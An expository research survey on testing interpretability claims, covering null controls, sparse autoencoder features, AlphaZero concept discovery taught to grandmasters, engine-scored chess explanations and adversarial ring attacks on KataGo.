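*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* puts numbers on how well an acceptance test works. It starts with a descriptive test $G$, which checks a candidate's defining property, such as how well a feature's activity matches a concept. The study pairs this with a consequence test $H$, which checks an implication of the claim. Each test gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Let $\mathcal V$ be a set of null controls, $\mathcal P$ a set of candidates known to be genuine, and $\mathcal C$ the candidates under study. The null acceptance rate (NAR), positive acceptance rate (PAR) and consequence agreement rate (CAR) are

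$$\text{NAR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal V} G(c), \qquad \text{PAR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal P} G(c),$$

$$\text{CAR} = \Pr_{c \sim \mathcal C}\big[H(c)=1 \mid G(c)=1,\ c \notin \mathcal V\big].$$

NAR is the share of fakes that pass, and PAR is the share of genuine candidates that pass. Researchers need both because a test that rejects everything has a perfect NAR of 0. CAR is the share of accepted genuine candidates that the consequence test supports.

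Physicists often try to describe a complicated system with fewer variables. One common requirement is closure, which means that the future values of the new variables can be predicted from their current values alone. The reduction $Q(x) = 0$, which maps every state $x$ of a chaotic system to zero, meets this requirement perfectly. Its law of motion is $\dot q = 0$, so the new variable is always zero and carries no information about the system.

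This constant reduction passed a closure test on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems. It failed on the other five only because the software had to evaluate their original equations at a point where they are undefined, and it passed on those too once the researchers moved the point. More data would not reveal the problem, since zero is always easy to predict. A second test checks whether the reduced description preserves measurable quantities chosen in advance, and the constant reduction failed it on all 129 systems.

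The researchers built 24 systems with known answers to check whether this second test also rejects good reductions. Closure alone accepted 47 of 72 nulls, a NAR of 0.65. The two tests together accepted none of the nulls and all 24 genuine reductions. But on the published chaotic systems, none of the program's own proposed reductions passed both tests, so those results show only that the tests can reject an empty candidate.

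The study's other physics experiments also pair a weak test with a stronger one. In one, the researchers tried to transfer a conservation law from one system to another. A check of structural similarity accepted two of six deliberately broken cases. A check that the quantity stayed constant in the second system rejected all six and accepted six genuine transfers. In another experiment, five directions in a model's parameters looked redundant because moving along them changed no measurement, but a test that varied them from point to point showed that four were symmetries with conserved quantities.

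The last experiment inferred an unseen particle from missing electric charge. A rule that ignored imbalances below 6% prevented false alarms from badly calibrated instruments. With this rule, the estimated hidden charge was 1.192, and the true value was 1.200. But the rule would miss a real particle carrying 5% of the charge.

**A similarity score that ignores the claim.** Suppose someone proposes a map $W$ that translates one network's activations into another's. Researchers often compare networks with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' activations for the same inputs, with averages subtracted, then

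$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The map $W$ appears nowhere in this formula. When the researchers rotated $W$ at random, its fit to new data fell from an $R^2$ of 0.82 to −0.96, which is worse than always guessing the average, but CKA stayed at 0.61.

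The descriptive test accepted a map if either score exceeded 0.5. It accepted 12 of 20 null maps for Pythia language models and 12 of 15 for ESM-2 protein models. The consequence test changed one network's activations at a single position, used $W$ to carry the change over to the other network, and compared the effects on the two networks' outputs. It rejected every null map and accepted the genuine map in every pair of networks.

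### From a matching feature to a causal one

The study's sparse autoencoder experiment shows that a test can reject every null and still accept many doubtful candidates. The descriptive test here was enrichment, which compares how often a word comes next when the feature is active with how often it comes next overall:

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{feature active})}{P(\text{word})}.$$

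A feature passed if its enrichment was above 4. In each of four settings, the researchers tested four nulls: a random direction, a scrambled feature, a noisy copy of a real feature and a feature that was almost never active. All 16 scored at most 1.2 and failed. The researchers write that this set "tests little", because the noise had removed nearly all of the copied features' enrichment, which was originally between 137 and 187.

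The consequence test removed each feature's contribution and measured the change in the model's loss, its error in predicting the next word. For a feature $f$ associated with word $C$, the score is

$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{SE}},$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the average increase in loss where $C$ comes next, $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is the increase elsewhere, and SE is the standard error of the difference. The test supports the feature if $S_f$ exceeds 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ is positive.

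Take an invented feature for the word "York". Suppose "York" comes next at 0.1% of all positions but at 4% of those where the feature is active, so its enrichment is 40. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct word. If ablation typically lowers this probability from 0.50 to 0.41 where "York" comes next, the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.89, and $\Delta L_C = 0.20$. Suppose the loss elsewhere rises by 0.02 and the standard error is 0.06. Then

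$$S_f = \frac{0.20 - 0.02}{0.06} = 3.0,$$

and the feature passes. If the loss had risen by 0.20 everywhere, the score would be zero, because the feature would matter to the model but not to "York" in particular. With fewer examples of "York" the standard error might be 0.12. The score would then be 1.5, and the same feature with the same effect would fail.

The researchers took the 150 most enriched features from each of four settings and could test 405 of these 600. Ablation supported 45% of those tested. They compared each feature with three controls from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly but had a different associated word. Only 0.5% of the controls passed when the result was decided by a majority of the three, and 2% passed when one control was used per feature. Enrichment is therefore evidence that a feature affects its word, but more than half of the tested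 features did not pass.

Some of those failures may come from the test itself. To check its sensitivity, the researchers ablated the directions along which the model's score for the word rises fastest, since these ought to matter.

| Model and layer | Enriched features supported | Matched controls supported | Directions expected to matter, detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
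| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

In the larger model, removing these directions often hurt other words more than the intended one, so the check did not work there. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the directions overall but supported only 40% of the enriched features. Missed strong effects cannot explain much of that gap. But real features may have weaker effects than these directions, so the test could miss more of them.

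The steering test activated each feature where it was normally inactive. Of the 405 features, 65% passed, including 100 that had failed the ablation test, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The steering test had no matched controls, so some of its successes may not be specific to the word.

The researchers had fixed their main analysis in advance but changed several parts after seeing a first result of 0.46 against 0.07. They also left out 191 features whose words were too rare in the test data, and counting those as failures lowers the rate from 0.45 to 0.31. All the language models had at most 410 million parameters, so the exact rates may not hold for larger ones.

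A feature that fails one intervention may still matter to the network, because the test may be too weak or another part of the network may compensate. If a feature passes every test, the network uses it, but it may still be a model error. Mottling, for example, would be an error if it came from the heart centres' scanner settings.

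## What did the AlphaZero chess studies confirm?

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a policy, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. A search procedure uses the network to explore continuations before each move. People have named and analysed chess ideas for centuries, so researchers could first check whether their methods find familiar ideas in the network, then look for unfamiliar ones.

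### Familiar concepts in a self-taught network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for concepts that chess players already had. They took formulas for ideas such as king safety and mobility from Stockfish 8, a leading chess engine, and wrote 116 others. For each concept, they trained linear probes at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training, usually on 100,000 positions from human games, and tested them on 30,000 more.

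For many concepts, probes on the raw board and on the untrained network scored low. Accuracy typically rose after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and it climbed over roughly the first ten of the network's twenty layers. Probes for random labels scored zero everywhere. Training had therefore made these concepts easier to read from the network, a conclusion that the sentiment probes on BERT could not support.

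McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's evaluations of positions from piece counts alone. As training went on, the weight of each piece settled close to the value that human players give it. These results are all correlations, so they do not show that AlphaZero uses the concepts. The probes also revealed little about the later layers, where their accuracy had usually levelled off. Using an unsupervised method, the researchers found other patterns in those layers, most of which remain unexplained. If AlphaZero represents concepts that people lack, they may be among these patterns.

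### Finding a concept in AlphaZero's choices

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of their 2023 study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for such ideas without human labels. They began with positions from AlphaZero's games where a slightly weaker version, from earlier in training, preferred a different move. Whatever explains AlphaZero's choice in such a position is probably something it learned late.

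AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and others that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues assume that the preferred line contains more of some concept than the rejected ones do. Let $z_t^{+}$ be the network's activations at step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ the activations at the same step of a rejected line that branches off at step $j$. The concept vector $v$ is the solution to

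$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\ j \le \tilde T,$$

where $T$ is the length of the line and $\tilde T$ is the last step at which a rejected line may branch off. The constraints require $v$ to score every position in the preferred line at least as high as its counterpart in a rejected line. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of $v$'s entries, leaves most entries at zero. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality points the other way.

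As written, the formula has a useless solution, $v = 0$, so in practice it needs another condition, such as a minimum gap between the two scores. Suppose the minimum gap is 1 and a layer has only three activations. If the preferred line's activations minus the rejected line's are $(2, 0, -1)$ at the first step and $(2, -1, 0)$ at the second, the solution is $v = (0.5, 0, 0)$. It produces a gap of exactly 1 at both steps and gives no weight to the second and third activations.

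Schut and colleagues tested the method on concepts that already had labels, using layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into policy and value. On new examples, the constraints held 99% of the time for the presence of a particular piece, 92% for strategic themes such as knight outposts, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts.

They then tested whether the vectors affect AlphaZero's moves by amplifying them:

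$$\tilde z = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\,v,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the change. Each strategic theme had 100 puzzles. Amplifying a theme's vector could make the network choose a correct move more often, and vectors that had done better on new examples helped more. This is some evidence that AlphaZero uses the vectors, but only for concepts that people already had.

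The study compared the altered network with the unaltered one, so the effect might come from shrinking the original activations rather than from the added vector. The best overall setting was $\beta = 0.01$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the formula halves the original activations and adds a vector only 1% as long as what remains. Useful controls would be to halve the activations without adding anything, or to replace the added vector with a random one of the same length.

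### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

Many of the vectors found in this way represent familiar concepts or apply to a single position. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, which one player should be able to teach another, so they first filtered for teachability. For each vector they collected prototypes, positions where the vector also separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. They then looked for a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. This student selection removed 97.6% of the concepts.

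Each student learned to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and was tested on the rest. A weak player should benefit from almost any lesson from a stronger one, so a control group learned AlphaZero's moves in random positions from its games. The students taught with prototypes improved more. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. However, a student could learn one of AlphaZero's consistent mistakes in the same way, so passing this test does not show that a concept is true.

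The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues collected activations for 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and as many from AlphaZero's. In layer 19, AlphaZero's positions varied along 8,269 independent directions and the human ones along 7,857, which suggested that AlphaZero's games contain something extra. Let $u_i^{h}$ and $u_i^{a}$ be the basis directions for the human and AlphaZero positions. The novelty score compares how well $k$ directions of each kind can rebuild a concept vector:

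$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2 .$$

If the human directions leave an error of 0.40 and AlphaZero's leave 0.25, the score is 0.15. A vector passed only if its score was positive for every $k$ tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first one. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

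The score measures novelty against a sample of games rather than against what players know, so an idea that every grandmaster knows but seldom gets to use could pass. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which may make them easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's directions regardless of what they represent. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is hard to establish, since any complex chess idea will resemble some familiar ones.

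### The test on four grandmasters

Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn the concepts. Each player worked on a different three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then spent an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, then solved a new set. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written comments showed incorrect reasoning.

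| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The 2023 version gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The journal version lists 7 of 15 but still reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 16 puzzles better. The difference hardly affects the total.

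The overall gain is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 40 if the puzzles are treated as independent. The real uncertainty is larger, because puzzles solved by the same player or built on the same concept are not independent. Only the first grandmaster's gain would be statistically significant by itself. All four players improved, but this would happen one time in 16 even if each was as likely to get worse as to get better.

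The results for individual concepts are also uncertain. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. Whole-number changes with this average and the same numbers of rises, ties and falls must have a standard error of at least 0.32. Even with that minimum error, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. The data therefore suggest some improvement, but its size is unclear, and Schut and colleagues describe the result as only a proof of concept.

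### What the grandmasters may have learned

Something other than the concepts could have caused the improvement. Schut and colleagues mention that the first round may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, although they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. They divided the puzzles between the two rounds at random, but with only four puzzles per concept in each round, one set could easily have been harder by chance.

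No grandmasters studied unrelated puzzles for comparison. The student networks had this control, and it would have been just as useful for people. If players who studied random AlphaZero games improved as much as those who studied the prototypes, the gain would reflect practice or familiarity with AlphaZero's style. A smaller improvement would suggest that the prototypes taught something more specific.

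It is also unclear whether the players first missed the moves because they lacked the concept or because they didn't calculate far enough. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. In one continuation, White later sacrifices the queen, which works after the pawn move but would lose without it. Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post about the study, points out that strong players often recognise an idea but miss a critical move several steps later. On this view, the grandmaster knew the concept but couldn't calculate as well as AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues agree that provoking a weakness is an old idea, but suggest that AlphaZero's way of combining it with the queen sacrifice may be new. The same player's score on this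 concept rose from none of four to two of four, which is consistent with either explanation.

In another case, the grandmaster seems not to have learned the concept at all, which was to gain space while accepting a loss of material. The player found AlphaZero's move in the first round, though not all the reasons behind it. In the final round, the player rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because Black could reply with a rook move and try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there and kept advancing the pawn. Schut and colleagues conclude that the concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples.

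A bigger problem is that the players were learning to match AlphaZero's moves, which are not always the only good ones. Schut and colleagues did not require the chosen move to be clearly better than the alternatives, since that would have left mostly tactical puzzles. They admit that in one drawn position, many other moves would have been equally good. In another, AlphaZero forced a draw at once, but a grandmaster called its choice "practically definitely a wrong move" and preferred to keep playing because the opponent might make a mistake.

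McGrath and colleagues provide evidence that some of AlphaZero's preferences are accidents of training. They trained it four times and compared the networks' policies in the Ruy Lopez, an opening where many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of 86–89%, and the other two gave the alternative 89–93%. A player who had learned to predict one network's moves would therefore often be wrong about a network with the opposite preference, even if the player understood chess just as well.

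Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's evaluations with the results of further games it played against itself. This can expose inconsistent judgements but not a mistake that AlphaZero makes every time. They also removed trivial positions with solutions known from theory, including those in tablebases, which are databases of completely solved endgames. This made the puzzles more interesting but left their answers without independent proof.

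The study's strongest result is therefore that examples selected using AlphaZero's vectors can teach another network to choose AlphaZero's moves. The study provides weaker evidence that the examples also teach people. It does not show that the moves are best, that grandmasters who learn them win more games, or that the ideas behind them are new to chess.

### Putting a concept into words

The grandmasters studied positions and moves, not explanations. Schut and colleagues wrote descriptions of some concepts, but they warn that words tend to oversimplify the concepts. Without a precise description, we have only a set of examples, not a general statement about chess that can be tested.

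In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) propose a way to test explanations that take the form of a statement. They asked language models to explain why Stockfish 18 prefers one move to another by writing a motif, a rule that a program can check as true or false of any position. The models saw four positions that followed the better move and four that followed the weaker one. A good motif should be true of the first group and false of the second, and should distinguish between the two kinds of position in the same way when tested on positions the model has not seen.

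Ordinary test positions can fail to expose a superficial motif. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the positives from the negatives only because the better move leads to boards with that pawn. Press and Golubev therefore added nearby negatives. They followed the better line for a while and then had the player give up the advantage, which produces a similar board without the feature that needs explaining. A motif's score is the lowest of its accuracies on the positives, the negatives and the nearby negatives.

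Eight language models averaged between 3.1% and 17.3% when asked directly. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, proposed a motif that only checked whether each queen stood on a certain square. It fitted all the examples but also every nearby negative, and scored zero. The models scored higher, at 17.4% to 29.6%, when they first collected motifs that occurred more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, and then chose from them.

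Fifteen titled players also compared pairs of explanations without seeing the scores. They preferred the higher-scoring one 60.8% of the time (95% interval 49.8% to 71.5%), and two players judging the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. An explanation can therefore appeal to an expert and still fail on similar positions. The score measures how well a motif separates good positions from bad ones, but as Press and Golubev say, it doesn't show whether the engine uses the motif.

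### Familiar concepts in unfamiliar positions

A concept may also hold only in the kind of position where researchers found it. Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, so memorised openings are useless but ideas such as control of the centre still apply. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used Chess960 to test a different network, a 270-million-parameter model that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search but is much weaker at Chess960. Strong players labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six familiar concepts.

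Probes trained on standard chess did worse on the new positions in every case. For knight outposts, one kind of probe fell from 83.6% to 72.4% accuracy. The losses ranged from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averaged about 8. Lomasov and colleagues describe the overall fall as 10–20%, which is larger than in their own results, and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns.

The fall could mean that the network represents outposts differently in Chess960, or that it represents them in the same way but the probe detects something that accompanies outposts only in standard chess. Probes trained on Chess960 alone could help to decide, but several did even worse than the transferred ones. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that these positions are harder for the network, but a probe trained on so few examples would also do badly.

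Probe accuracy also fell deeper in the network, from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a shift from human-like to "alien" thinking. But the early layers are close to the board input, so some of their accuracy may come from the input itself. McGrath and colleagues' comparisons with the raw board and an untrained network would help to show how much. The experiment is not direct evidence about AlphaZero, but it is a good reason to test Schut and colleagues' concepts in Chess960 before treating them as general principles.

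### Tracing a single move

More recent work traces how a network computes its move, which can show which features affect the choice. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that began as a reimplementation of AlphaZero. They trained sparse substitutes for the network's layers, similar to the sparse autoencoders described earlier, except that they reproduce what a layer computes from its input instead of copying its activations. The researchers then altered individual features and measured how the probability of each move changed.

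In their main example, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. Without search, the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8% and ranks a pawn capture higher, at 35.8%.

| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block the signal from d3 to h7 in three bishop features | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice those features' contribution | 0.7% |
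| Mark h7 as defended by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Remove White's pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |
| Remove the feature that detects the pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

The changes to the bishop and rook features make sense as chess, since the mate depends on the bishop's support and would fail if the rook defended h7. The fall to 0.7% calls for some caution, because subtracting a feature's contribution once removes it, and subtracting it twice pushes the network in the opposite direction. Blocking the signal is the fairer test, and it had a modest effect, perhaps because other features carry the same information.

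The pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the mate, yet the network's response to it nearly rules out the winning move. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes the network give too much weight to defense, partly through a feature for exchanging queens. When they altered that feature directly, the mating move gained only 3.6 percentage points, so most of how the pawn leads to the missed mate remains unexplained. They also examined only a handful of positions in this detail, all in one network, and could not interpret some of its features. The main finding does not depend on those details, because the interventions show that the pawn feature suppresses the mating move, and the rules of chess are enough to show that this is a mistake.

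## Can a superhuman engine's own judgement serve as the standard of correctness?

The rules of chess alone settled the case of the missed checkmate, but they can settle few other positions. For the rest, researchers usually treat a strong engine's preferred move as correct, as Schut and colleagues did when they graded grandmasters on whether they matched AlphaZero's moves. An engine that outplays every human usually evaluates moves better than a human does, but when it is wrong, an explanation that agrees with it is wrong too.

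### Which standards do games offer?

The most reliable standard is a tablebase, or endgame table, which a program builds by working backwards from positions where the game is over. The program finds the positions from which a player can win in one move, then those where the opponent cannot avoid losing, and continues until no new wins appear. The remaining positions are draws. By 2018, such tables covered chess positions with up to seven pieces, including kings. They can settle whether a particular ending is a win but do not explain why, and they do not cover most of the positions that players care about.

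Exact answers are even scarcer in Go. KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo* (2026) that the largest boards with a rigorous solution are 5×5 or possibly 5×6. The normal board is 19×19. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) therefore compares KataGo's moves with perfect play on endgame puzzles that an exact solver can solve. It also reports that two programs for the board game awari had seemed almost perfect until exact analysis showed that they had chosen a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

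Where no exact answer exists, researchers can play the position out. The result does not depend on anyone's evaluation, so if White keeps losing a position that an engine rates as winning for White, either the rating or White's play is wrong. But a bad plan can succeed because the opponent never finds the refutation, which is especially likely when an engine plays itself, because both sides have the same blind spots.

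A second engine that is stronger or has a different design is a useful standard, though a weaker one than a solved position. It can expose mistakes that come from shallow search or from accidents of training, such as the opposite preferences that four AlphaZero networks developed in the Ruy Lopez, but not mistakes that both engines make.

The weakest standard is the evaluation of the engine under study. It can show whether a person's judgement or an explanation matches the engine's evaluations, and a longer search may correct the engine's initial evaluation. But if the search doesn't correct a false judgement, that judgement will look the same as knowledge.

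### A false belief in KataGo

The Go engine KataGo provides the clearest example of such a judgement. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling all its liberties, which are the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

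*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes opponents, called adversaries, that were trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. An adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see its weights. The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass and end the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The second trained against a version of KataGo that had been stopped from passing too early, and its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own.

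The second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones connected in a ring, then captures the whole group. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. It often detects the danger only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones.

Search did not solve the problem. Go researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of times the program extends its analysis of possible continuations before it moves. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

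People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

The misjudged ring is a model error, because KataGo relies on that judgement to choose moves. A faithful explanation of KataGo would therefore include the claim that the ring is safe, and KataGo's evaluation would support the claim with great confidence. KataGo's games against itself would seldom contradict the claim, because they rarely contain rings.

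A game's result is good evidence that the loser made a mistake, but weaker evidence that the winner's ideas were sound. The adversary beats KataGo almost every time but loses to human amateurs, who avoid the blunders that KataGo makes. Judged only by its record against KataGo, it would look like a brilliant player.

The researchers also looked for the error inside the network by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed those channels in a similar way. These results suggest where the network processes rings, but the activations alone did not show that its judgement was false. The researchers knew which positions to compare because KataGo had already lost the games.

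### Why other engines make the same mistake

The adversary trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These figures understate the weakness, because the adversary plans its moves as if it were playing KataGo. People have adapted the strategy to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

A second engine is a much weaker check on the first if they share errors. Suppose each engine misjudges 2% of positions. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.04% of positions. If three-quarters of each engine's mistakes come from the same blind spot, both will be wrong in about 1.5%, almost forty times as many. Someone who sees only that the engines agree can't tell which case applies.

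One possible cause was the design of the networks. All of these programs probably use convolutional networks, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails on a large ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training a Go program based on a vision transformer, a design that can compare distant parts of the board directly. At 65,536 visits, where it played at about the level of the best humans, the program lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer.

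Convolution is therefore not necessary for the flaw. The remaining possible cause is self-play, the training process all of these programs share, though Tseng and colleagues do not rule out a more general weakness of deep learning. A program that practises only against itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would normally create. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, a KataGo developer adds that what the network learns from ordinary fights between groups does not carry over well to rings. There are also a huge number of different rings to learn, because the right judgement depends on the ring's size, each group's liberties and the state of the stones inside.

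Wu gives an example of a rule that works for ordinary groups but fails for rings. Some eyes are false, meaning that the opponent can eventually force the player to fill them. As a rough guide, an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four diagonal points around it. But if the group forms a loop, the stones beside the eye may stay connected around the loop, which makes the eye real. The rule would therefore make a ring look weaker than it is, whereas KataGo overrates its own ring during the attack, so the example does not fully explain KataGo's mistake. Wu acknowledges that nobody is entirely sure of the cause.

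Another shared blind spot is Problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyōron*, an eighteenth-century collection of Go puzzles. It contains a huge group that looks easy to capture but that the opponent must leave alone until the right moment. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a report on KataGo's development, earlier programs failed almost completely on it. Wu trained a copy of KataGo specially on this position, and within a week it had found promising moves that were missing from the human analyses he knew of. Volunteers then spent months training it further and checking its suggestions. Go Magic quotes Wu as saying that people and the program together did a little better than either alone.

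### What later defences achieved

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022, and later versions learned to beat the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against two of these versions. They also tried a more systematic defence, nine rounds in which an adversary searched for a new attack and KataGo learned to resist it.

| Program | Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
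|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring positions in training | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring positions in training | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Added positions from both attacks above | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Repeated attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Repeated attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
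| Transformer program | Different network design | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries in the series, and the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. But none of the defended programs could reliably withstand a new adversary. Most successful attacks still used rings, with changes in size or in the stones inside that made little difference to a human defender.

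By March 2026, KataGo correctly judged the vast majority of the ring positions it had once got wrong. Wu told Go Magic that the improvement came from adding many more examples by hand, and that the network would still misjudge some combinations. He considers the underlying research problem unsolved. KataGo has since gained transformer networks, and *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they misread complicated fights less often. Given what happened to the earlier transformer program, the new design alone is not a good reason to think the ring problem is solved.

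A repaired engine is a better standard for testing extracted claims than the old one, but mainly for the kinds of mistakes that people have already found. A good score on known ring positions does not show how many other blind spots remain.

### Scoring explanations with an engine

Press and Golubev rely heavily on the engine Stockfish 18 in their test of chess explanations. It generated the continuations and evaluated the resulting positions, and so determined which answers counted as correct. The better move had to give a fairly modest advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), which corresponds to a winning chance of about 57–61%. The alternative had to be at least 75 centipawns worse.

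The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" shows how nearby negatives work. Stockfish's best move is the pawn capture cxd4, and its second choice is the queen capture Qxb5. The pawn is on d6 only in the positions that follow cxd4, so the motif seems to explain the difference between the two moves. But if the player with the advantage makes a weaker move later in the same line, the advantage disappears and the pawn is still on d6.

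Suppose this rule gives the right answer for all eight unseen positives and all eight unseen negatives but the wrong answer for all eight nearby negatives. Its score would be zero, despite an average accuracy of 67%, because only the group with the lowest accuracy counts.

The scores rose when the language models collected general motifs first, a method that Press and Golubev call BinProp. For each proposed motif $f$, BinProp calculates how much more often it is true in winning positions ($W$) than in losing ones ($L$):

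$$\Delta(f) = \Pr[f=1 \mid W] - \Pr[f=1 \mid L].$$

"The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so its $\Delta$ is 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps motifs with a $\Delta$ above one point and rejects most that largely duplicate another. After 100 proposals, it explains a move by choosing up to three motifs that have a high $\Delta$ and fit the example positions.

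The average score of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 3.1% to 29.6%, the largest gain among the eight models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the smallest gain, 4.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. The ranking formula seems to matter little, since choosing at random among motifs that fitted the examples worked about as well for the four models tested. Even the best score is low, so most of these explanations failed on at least one of the three groups of positions.

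Press and Golubev also tested whether higher-scoring motifs capture better chess knowledge. They repeatedly drew ten motifs and fitted a simple formula to predict Stockfish's evaluations from them. They then checked how often the formula favoured the same continuation as Stockfish. Formulas built from higher-scoring sets of motifs matched Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

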